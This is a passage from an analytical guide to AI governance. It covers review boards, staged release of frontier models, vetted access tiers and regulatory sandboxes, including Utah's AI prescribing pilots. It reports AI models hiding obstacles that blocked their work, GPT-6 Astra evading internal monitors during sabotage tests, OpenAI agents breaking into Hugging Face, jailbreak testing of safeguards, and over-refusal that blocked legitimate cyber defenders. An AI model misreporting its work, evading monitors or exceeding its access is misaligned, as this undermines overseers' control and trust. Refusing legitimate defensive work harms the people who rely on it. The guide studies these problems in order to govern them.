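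This is good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a commercially valuable release, but weaker evidence that they could do so however much money the company stood to lose. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable, so it was giving up weeks or months of sales rather than its place in the market.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This resembles the first fault for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. It may well have been much milder in the new model, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard or a lower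 one without knowing how much dishonesty the company tolerates.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

A board can only judge the evidence that someone prepares for it. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did much of this work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

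"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Constantin and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate teams now hold responsibility for separate subjects, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. That matters if a danger crosses subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking ability to escape monitoring during a biology test. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, because Jain receives the work from all three areas, but one executive with many other duties is a poor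 substitute for people whose job is to look for dangers that cross subjects.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after reorganising the team, so its safety staff could still find a serious problem and get a release stopped. But both faults were of a kind that standard alignment tests look for.

### How long the queue gets

A board can also unintentionally block a release by taking too long to decide. If cases arrive at a rate of λ a week and the board can clear μ a week, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. A board that can clear 10 cases a week and receives 9.5 takes 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 weeks on average, with about 19 cases in progress at any time. One more case a fortnight would use up the spare capacity, and the queue would then grow without limit.

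The formula applies when cases arrive at random, the board handles them one at a time in order, and handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The arrival and handling rates must also stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. If a few cases take far longer than the rest, the average wait is longer than the formula predicts.

If a written rule approves 75% of cases, perhaps all those in the lowest risk tier, the board receives only 2.375 a week, and the average wait falls to 1/(10 − 2.375) = 0.13 weeks, or about a day. But the rule approves the easy cases. If the harder ones take longer and the board can clear only four a week, the average wait is 1/(4 − 2.375) = 0.62 weeks, or a little over four days. If the board can clear fewer than about 2.9 a week, the average wait would be longer than the original two weeks.

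How often the board meets also limits how quickly it can decide. If it meets once a fortnight, a case submitted on a random day waits a week on average for the next meeting. To bring the wait close to one day, members must be able to decide between meetings.

These formulas may not apply to some hospitals. Elion's survey suggests that some receive AI proposals faster than they decide them, so their queues keep growing. These hospitals must turn some proposals away, add reviewers or decide more of them by rule.

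*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests a rule-based sorter of this kind on the actions of AI agents. The sorter allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person. A single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. An action goes to a person if it matches no rule, or if it would otherwise be allowed but evidence is missing. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the sorter chose the intended answer 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, however, it was more cautious than the two people who labelled them. A cautious sorter makes fewer dangerous mistakes but sends more cases to the board, so a hospital that hopes to remove 75% of its queue may remove much less.

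The rule will also approve some tools that should have gone to the board, and no board member will see them. At 9.5 cases a week, it would approve about 370 a year. If one in a hundred of those approvals were wrong, that would be nearly four a year. The hospital could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of the automatic approvals.

### Whether review committees work

The most common complaint about review boards is that they approve everything, and few boards publish enough to show whether this is true. Microsoft requires its staff to report AI projects that could seriously affect people's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 such submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023, but this count doesn't show how often projects are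 refused. The company has turned customers away. In 2019, for example, its president, Brad Smith, said it had refused to supply face recognition to a Californian police agency for officers' cars and body cameras.

*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's assessments of six AI tools, which covered ethics, finances and a simulation of how useful each tool would be. Two of the six moved on to planning and implementation, so approval was not automatic. However, six cases are too few for a reliable approval rate, and a hospital may drop a tool because it costs too much rather than because it is unsafe.

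A board that approves most projects may still be useful, because teams may change their projects to get through. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a Stanford panel that AI researchers had to satisfy before receiving grant money. The panel worked with applicants on their projects' risks to society instead of just passing or failing them. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. Researchers may exaggerate this influence to please the panel, but their answers are still a better measure of its usefulness than the refusal rate.

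Research ethics committees, which approve studies on human subjects, have a much longer but mixed record. For *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and a surgical gel, and submitted a fake study of the gel to three commercial committees. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast earned its fees from the companies whose studies it reviewed, and a company that disliked its decisions could use another committee. One case can't prove that the fees caused the approval, but they gave Coast a reason to be less strict. A product manager who can choose between review boards, or help to appoint one, creates a similar incentive.

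The investigators' method is worth copying. A hospital could occasionally send its board a proposal with a serious planted flaw, as it planted dangerous doses to test its pharmacists. If the board approves the proposal, the hospital learns that its review is weak before a patient is harmed.

Committees also disagree about identical cases. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) followed one observational study through the committees of 43 US veterans' medical centres. Thirty-one required a full review and ten a quicker one. One exempted the study from review, although it didn't qualify, and one refused it as too risky. At least some of these committees must have misjudged the study or misread the rules. More expertise would probably help, but these were experienced committees reviewing a familiar kind of research.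 AI boards have had far less practice, and their cases change faster. Recording past decisions with reasons, and checking new cases against them, might improve consistency as much as recruiting another specialist.

But fear of blame pushes boards towards refusing or delaying. Staff on the veterans' study spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on approvals, for research that tested no new treatment. Green and colleagues didn't measure the committees' motives, but the pattern fits the complaint that drug regulators fear a mistaken approval more than a needless delay.

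Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found plenty of research on how American ethics committees are organised and how much they differ, but very little on whether they keep participants safe. That is their main purpose, and review had been compulsory for decades. AI boards could avoid the same gap by recording what they changed in each case, how long the review took and what happened to the system afterwards. They should also record the projects they refused, since a similar tool at another hospital may later show whether the refusal was right.

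## Staged release: widening access step by step

A board that is unsure about the reply tool can approve it for one ward and decide about the others later. This is a staged release only if the board decides on each new ward based on how the tool worked in the last one, rather than adding a ward every month regardless of the results.

There are four ways to widen access, shown here for the reply tool:

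| What widens | Early step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Ten volunteer nurses | Every nurse |
| Which abilities are on | Replies about appointments | Replies about symptoms too |
| How people reach the model | Through the vendor's online service | As a copy on the hospital's own computers |
| Volume | 50 drafts a day | No limit |

The hospital could let every nurse use the tool for appointments while a few try it for questions about symptoms. Frontier developers now do something similar, giving the public a restricted version of a model and a few vetted users a less restricted one.

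### GPT-2

In an early example of staged release, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, in steps during 2019. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also wanted researchers to discuss how to publish risky work. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

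With the final release, OpenAI listed what it and its partners had learned. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI was more willing to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the version before it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

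OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This offered limited reassurance, because the public had used only the smaller versions and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. But withholding the model was also achieving less, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI said it completed the planned steps to give other developers a full test case of staged release.

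The researcher Connor Leahy replicated the model and planned to publish it against OpenAI's strategy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI's release schedule therefore depended partly on the restraint of people it didn't control.

Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to verify, while policy specialists were mostly pleased. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

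### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged developers' options in six levels:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use part of the system while the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's service | Midjourney |
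| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter their own copy | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and other components | BLOOM |

Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can audit a model more thoroughly and large companies hold less of the power, but developers lose control over misuse. Staged release is listed as a level, but it is a way of moving between the other levels. Stability AI, for example, planned in 2022 to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, so the company could no longer choose when to release them.

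### From Mythos Preview to Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It didn't release the model to the public. Under a scheme that it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Access then widened:

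| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Glasswing expands | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with extra safeguards | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| After 12 June | Suspension of both models following a US government order | Nobody, until Anthropic restored access |
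| 21 August | Security scans that run on Mythos 5 | Business customers, who receive findings and suggested repairs |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public and vetted partners, respectively |
| 6 October | New programme with three levels of access | Security professionals who pass checks |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public and vetted users, respectively |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. To make the public version safe, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests, rather than making the model itself less capable. When a classifier detects a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also check for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic also began keeping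 business customers' traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

The timing is hard to explain from these measures alone. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it said that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had also written that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise and sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic probably gave up precision for speed, since it said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad.

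Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Both reasons could be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered because Anthropic hadn't published what test result would trigger the release.

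The evidence for the safeguards was good but limited. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets round the safeguards on almost any request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The public could also roughly match the bounty's testing time in a day if a thousand people each spent an hour trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale.

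Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affect some users much more than others. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write marketing plans may never notice the safeguards, while a biologist may get the weaker model's answers most of the time.

### How vetted access works

At first, organisations had few formal ways to get the unrestricted model. They had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access by the time Fable 5 appeared, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic now takes applications, and publishes the requirements in *Cyber Verification Program*:

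| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

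The hospital's security team would normally apply for Defense Access. It would have to prove the hospital's identity, describe its work and confirm basic protections, such as replacing its access keys every seven days. Higher tiers require more proof. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and evidence of a recent job, among other things. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data at every tier, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

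Some customers don't need direct access to the model. In the scans Anthropic introduced in August, Mythos 5 examines a customer's code and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is less risky because customers can't steer the model towards an attack. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the method depends on ensuring customers scan only code they own.

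### GPT-6 Astra's route

OpenAI divided access in a similar way for GPT-6 Astra, which it had classified as Critical for cybersecurity. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's vetted-user programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. More defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, one of the programme's two levels. In August, OpenAI had said that Blue removed the system-level cyber filters from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other level, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specially for security work.

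OpenAI released the general version of GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it "in the coming days", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days is enough time to discover that a service keeps crashing, but not to learn much about misuse.

The general version refuses advanced cyber tasks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the example of writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and complied with 8.5%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests include only forbidden requests, so a model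 that refused everything would score 100%.

OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task that reaches the model through other software stops. If the hospital's systems sent Astra a batch of work overnight, staff might not find out until morning that it had stopped.

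Excessive refusals can also help attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Many other defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A vetting programme helps only if defenders joined before the attack, because even a two-day review is too slow during one.

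### What a small release can teach

An early step is most informative when its users resemble later users. Glasswing's partners were vetted organisations that wanted to protect their own software, so their good behaviour was little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Anthropic's partial answer was to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous, public Opus model. This would expose the safeguards to ordinary users and some attackers. But criminals have less reason to spend weeks breaking into a weaker model, so the safeguards might look stronger than they are.

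The hospital has a milder version of this problem. Nurses who volunteer to try the reply tool probably like new software and may check its drafts with unusual care. Including a few reluctant nurses would give a better idea of what will happen when everyone has to use it.

Some problems show up even in a small release. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. It was far better to learn this while only about 50 organisations had the model than after attackers had it too.

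Rare harms are harder to catch. A trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in a million sessions. Other harms occur only at scale. For example, the mass-produced deception that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would be hard to see in a trial with a few research partners.

Even a problem that occurs may go unnoticed. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, but found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is unclear how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI cautioned in a later update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

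The developer also has to act on what it learns, and developers' record on this is mixed. OpenAI said in August 2019 that partners' findings or malicious use could change its plan for GPT-2, but it didn't say which findings would be bad enough, and it went ahead with the final release despite the propaganda experiment. In 2026, Anthropic waited for "robust" safeguards and OpenAI said it would widen Astra's cyber access when the model had "the right calibration". An outsider can't tell from either phrase what result would keep access closed. Both companies did delay releases that would have earned them money, which is some evidence that they take the steps seriously.

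The hospital can do better by writing its conditions down before it starts, so that an enthusiastic manager would find it harder to explain away a bad result. For example, the hospital might open a second ward only if nurses on the first have caught every dangerous draft for eight weeks, and go back to the old way of writing replies if a dangerous draft reaches a patient.

### Taking access back

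Staging is safer when the organisation can undo a step. The developer of a hosted model can do this quickly because the model runs on computers it controls. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the government order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across both industries. A developer that expects this reaction may hesitate to withdraw a model over a moderate safety problem, and will hesitate more as more customers depend on the model. Withdrawal also can't recover what users have already taken, such as an exploit that an attacker built with the model.

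Downloadable weights are different because the user has the whole model. As with stolen weights, whoever holds them can train away the refusals and give copies to others, and the developer may never know. Taking down the original file stops new downloads from that site but doesn't remove existing copies. At each step of GPT-2's release, OpenAI could have cancelled the next step but could not have recalled the weights it had already published.

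Restricting who may download the weights helps only a little. Solaiman points out that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved researchers pass weights to unauthorised people, though the restriction still makes unauthorised access harder. The cost of running a model is another obstacle. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. But people can rent processors, and one of the smaller models DeepSeek derived from R1 could run on a personal computer.

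Releasing weights last is still sensible. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights once developers understand the model's safety better. Hosted use would show what ordinary users do and which filters fail, but much less about what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for a new purpose. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore has to test modified versions itself and be confident that the model would be acceptable for anyone to use for as long as copies exist.

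For the hospital, a copy that nobody can withdraw may be an advantage. Solaiman and colleagues note that running a model locally gives users more privacy and guarantees access to the same version. A hospital using an open model for meeting summaries would have been unaffected by June's suspension, and staff discussions would have stayed on its own computers. These benefits are a good reason to release the weights of models that could do little harm, but they don't make releasing the weights safer for a model that can break into power grids.

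### Who gets the tools first

Selective access gives large companies an advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest technology firms. Axios argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have become "kingmakers" in cybersecurity because they choose which companies can use the best tools, and a security firm without access may be unable to compete with one that has it. Smaller organisations, which criminals also attack, may remain exposed for longer.

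A staged release can benefit people without access to the model, because protecting widely used software protects everyone who runs it. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small clinic that installs the update benefits without using Mythos.

Refusing access to everyone would be fairer in one sense, but it could leave defenders worse off. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders favoured access to AI, warns that attackers can use open models just behind the frontier, steal advanced ones or build their own. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Early access therefore gives defenders a temporary head start, and it makes sense to offer it first to those who can repair the most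 software in that time.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting low-risk abilities widely, managing access to medium-risk ones and restricting the most dangerous to a few defenders. It adds that many defenders lack the money and expertise to use the tools they are offered. Being able to apply for access doesn't help a clinic with no security staff, which would gain more from finished repairs or outside help. Some of the AI companies' spending has gone towards such help. Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

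A rival security firm still has grounds for complaint despite the subsidies and repairs. Its customers may be safer because Microsoft had early access, but it loses business to competitors with better tools. Anthropic's published requirements improve on private lobbying, since a rejected firm can see what it lacked and reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still decides, and it sells its own security product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run access tiers. That would remove the conflict of interest, though a regulator would need enough technical staff to judge applications quickly. A smaller change would let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

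## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials with real users

In a staged release, the developer normally decides who gets a product early, whereas in a regulatory sandbox a public authority must approve the trial and then supervises it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known early sandbox in 2016 for firms with new financial products. More than fifty countries have since set up similar financial sandboxes, but sandboxes for AI are newer and much rarer.

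### From application to exit

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's reply tool wants it to answer simple questions about medicines without a nurse, in a place where only licensed staff may give such advice. The vendor applies to the sandbox, naming the rule that prevents this and the harm the tool might do. The authority checks whether the vendor has the skill and money to run a trial, and whether patients could benefit enough to justify the risk.

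If the authority accepts the vendor, the two agree on a testing plan. The plan might let 500 adults at two clinics use the tool for six months, exclude pregnant patients, and have a nurse approve every reply for the first month. The vendor reports its results during the trial, and the authority can end it early. Afterwards, an exit report records what happened. The vendor must then obey the ordinary rule again, unless the authority extends the trial or legislators change the rule for everyone.

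Not every sandbox relaxes a rule, and some trials on real people take place outside any sandbox:

| Arrangement | What changes for the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with waivers | The authority suspends or adjusts a named rule | Utah's AI sandbox |
| Sandbox with guidance only | The rules stay the same, but the authority explains how to meet them | The Norwegian data protection authority's AI sandbox |
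| Real-world testing outside a sandbox | The firm may try an unfinished product on people under an approved plan, with less day-to-day contact | Article 60 of the EU AI Act |

A waiver removes one of the patient's protections, in this case the licensed nurse, and replaces it with the authority's supervision. Guidance leaves the protection in place but does not help a firm whose product is plainly illegal. The Utah Legislature provided for both, with "regulatory mitigation" agreements that relax a rule and "joint interpretation" agreements that settle how a rule applies.

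### The EU scheme

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office set up its own sandbox, with priority for start-ups and other smaller firms, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports.

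Few countries have made much progress with sandboxes. Spain admitted twelve high-risk systems to a pilot in 2025 and later published guides for other firms. Denmark and France have run smaller schemes that mostly advise on data protection law. There is no agreed count of sandboxes, partly because schemes that began before the Act may not meet its requirements.

Under Article 57, a participant can develop and test a system under a plan agreed with the authority. The participant leaves with an exit report and written proof of what it did, and the bodies that later assess the product must count these in its favour. Smaller firms normally pay nothing. Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions and only for systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as health.

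The authority can't fine a participant under the Act if the participant follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant is still liable for damage to other people. If a CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects applicants during a trial, they can sue just as they could outside the sandbox.

The new dates make the scheme less useful for preparing to comply. The high-risk duties for hiring, credit and the other Annex III areas begin on 2 December 2027, only four months after the sandbox deadline. An authority may take up to three months to answer an application, so if a sandbox opens on the deadline, a firm that applies that day might start its trial only a few weeks before the duties begin.

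Article 60 offers another route to real-world testing for Annex III systems. A firm sends a testing plan to the national authority and may start after 30 days without an answer, unless national law requires express approval. Approval by default gives firms a reason to submit confusing plans, as with late cases at a review board. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. The Omnibus extended the rules on real-world testing from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

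The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused because of a faulty score. An employer can't easily reconsider a rejected applicant once it has given the job to someone else, so a hiring test would be safer if the tool ranked applicants in shadow mode.

### How Utah runs its trials

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lists five tests a firm must pass to run a trial. The firm must have the technical skill, enough money, and a workable plan to reduce the risks. The likely benefits to consumers must outweigh those risks, and the trial's size and length must be appropriate to them. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of 12 months each.

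According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI office can relax a rule only if the agency responsible for that rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs. Outside clinicians review medical proposals, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times.

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, was the first to get permission to renew prescriptions this way. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine they already take. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and applies clinical guidelines. It can then either approve a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

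Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses acne and prescribes a first treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists it as one of three new pilots, alongside another for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) notes that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

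Human review becomes less strict in stages. The Doctronic column below comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Nolla column comes from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

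| Stage | Doctronic: refills | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

The AI office describes Nolla's steps differently. It says two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, and the last stage is a monthly sample of at least 10%. Over "hundreds of cases", the tool must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stop" (a rule that blocks certain patients) before it can leave the first stage. A hundred patients won't produce hundreds of cases unless many of them come back, so at least one of these accounts must be incomplete.

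### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

Suppose a fault affects a fixed share of patients and the reviewing physician recognises it every time. The chance that it appears at least once is:

| Share of patients affected | In the first 100 | In the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Nolla's first two stages would almost certainly expose a common fault, such as regularly recommending too strong a cream, but would probably miss one that affects one patient in a thousand. By the rule of three, even 500 patients without a serious mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

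The numbers are even weaker evidence for unusual patients. Nolla's tool must turn away pregnant applicants. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, the first 100 include about two, and blocking both does little to show that the block works. Testing the tool on several hundred invented patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely ill would be better. The AI office has outside firms and academic groups stress-test the pilots' safeguards, and they could run this test.

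The final sample is better at catching a general decline in accuracy than a single mistake. If one prescription in a month is dangerous, a random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. But if a software update causes errors in 5% of prescriptions, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them.

Some harm appears only after a physician has reviewed the prescription, such as a rash that a cream causes a week later. Utah therefore requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. This works only if patients report the harm and somebody connects it to the prescription.

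I think these limits are tolerable for acne. Nolla's tool can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, so it cannot prescribe isotretinoin, a much more dangerous acne drug. This restriction probably protects patients more than the review numbers do.

Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and diabetes drugs, so 250 patients works out to little more than one per drug. Doctronic could have passed the first stage with hundreds of uneventful refills of blood pressure drugs and hardly any of blood thinners. Utah later changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 refills in that group. It also removed butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list. These corrections were sensible, but it would have been better to make them before the launch.

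### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

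Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would question roughly 65 of them. A second physician reviewed the questioned cases. At least one physician was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent the second physician some renewals that the first had approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the AI office has started an independent review.

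It is also unclear what agreement rate Doctronic has to reach, because its agreement lists the rate as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. Legion Health, which runs a later refill pilot for mental health drugs, must exceed 98% on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that test. But a physician who asks for another blood test doesn't necessarily think the refill was dangerous, and two physicians often disagree. It is hard to say whether 91% is good without knowing how often a second physician would question refills that human doctors had approved.

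Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI office welcomes caution and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic loosens the system, the earlier agreement rate will no longer be good evidence for the loosened version.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after its launch. In April 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the drug still works and is still safe given the patient's dose, side effects and other medicines.

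The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, as the Utah Department of Commerce explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). By then the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but News From The States noted that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately misused the system. The physicians' review is a good answer to fears about the first stage, but not to the board's objection to the later stages, in which refills go out before anyone has looked at them.

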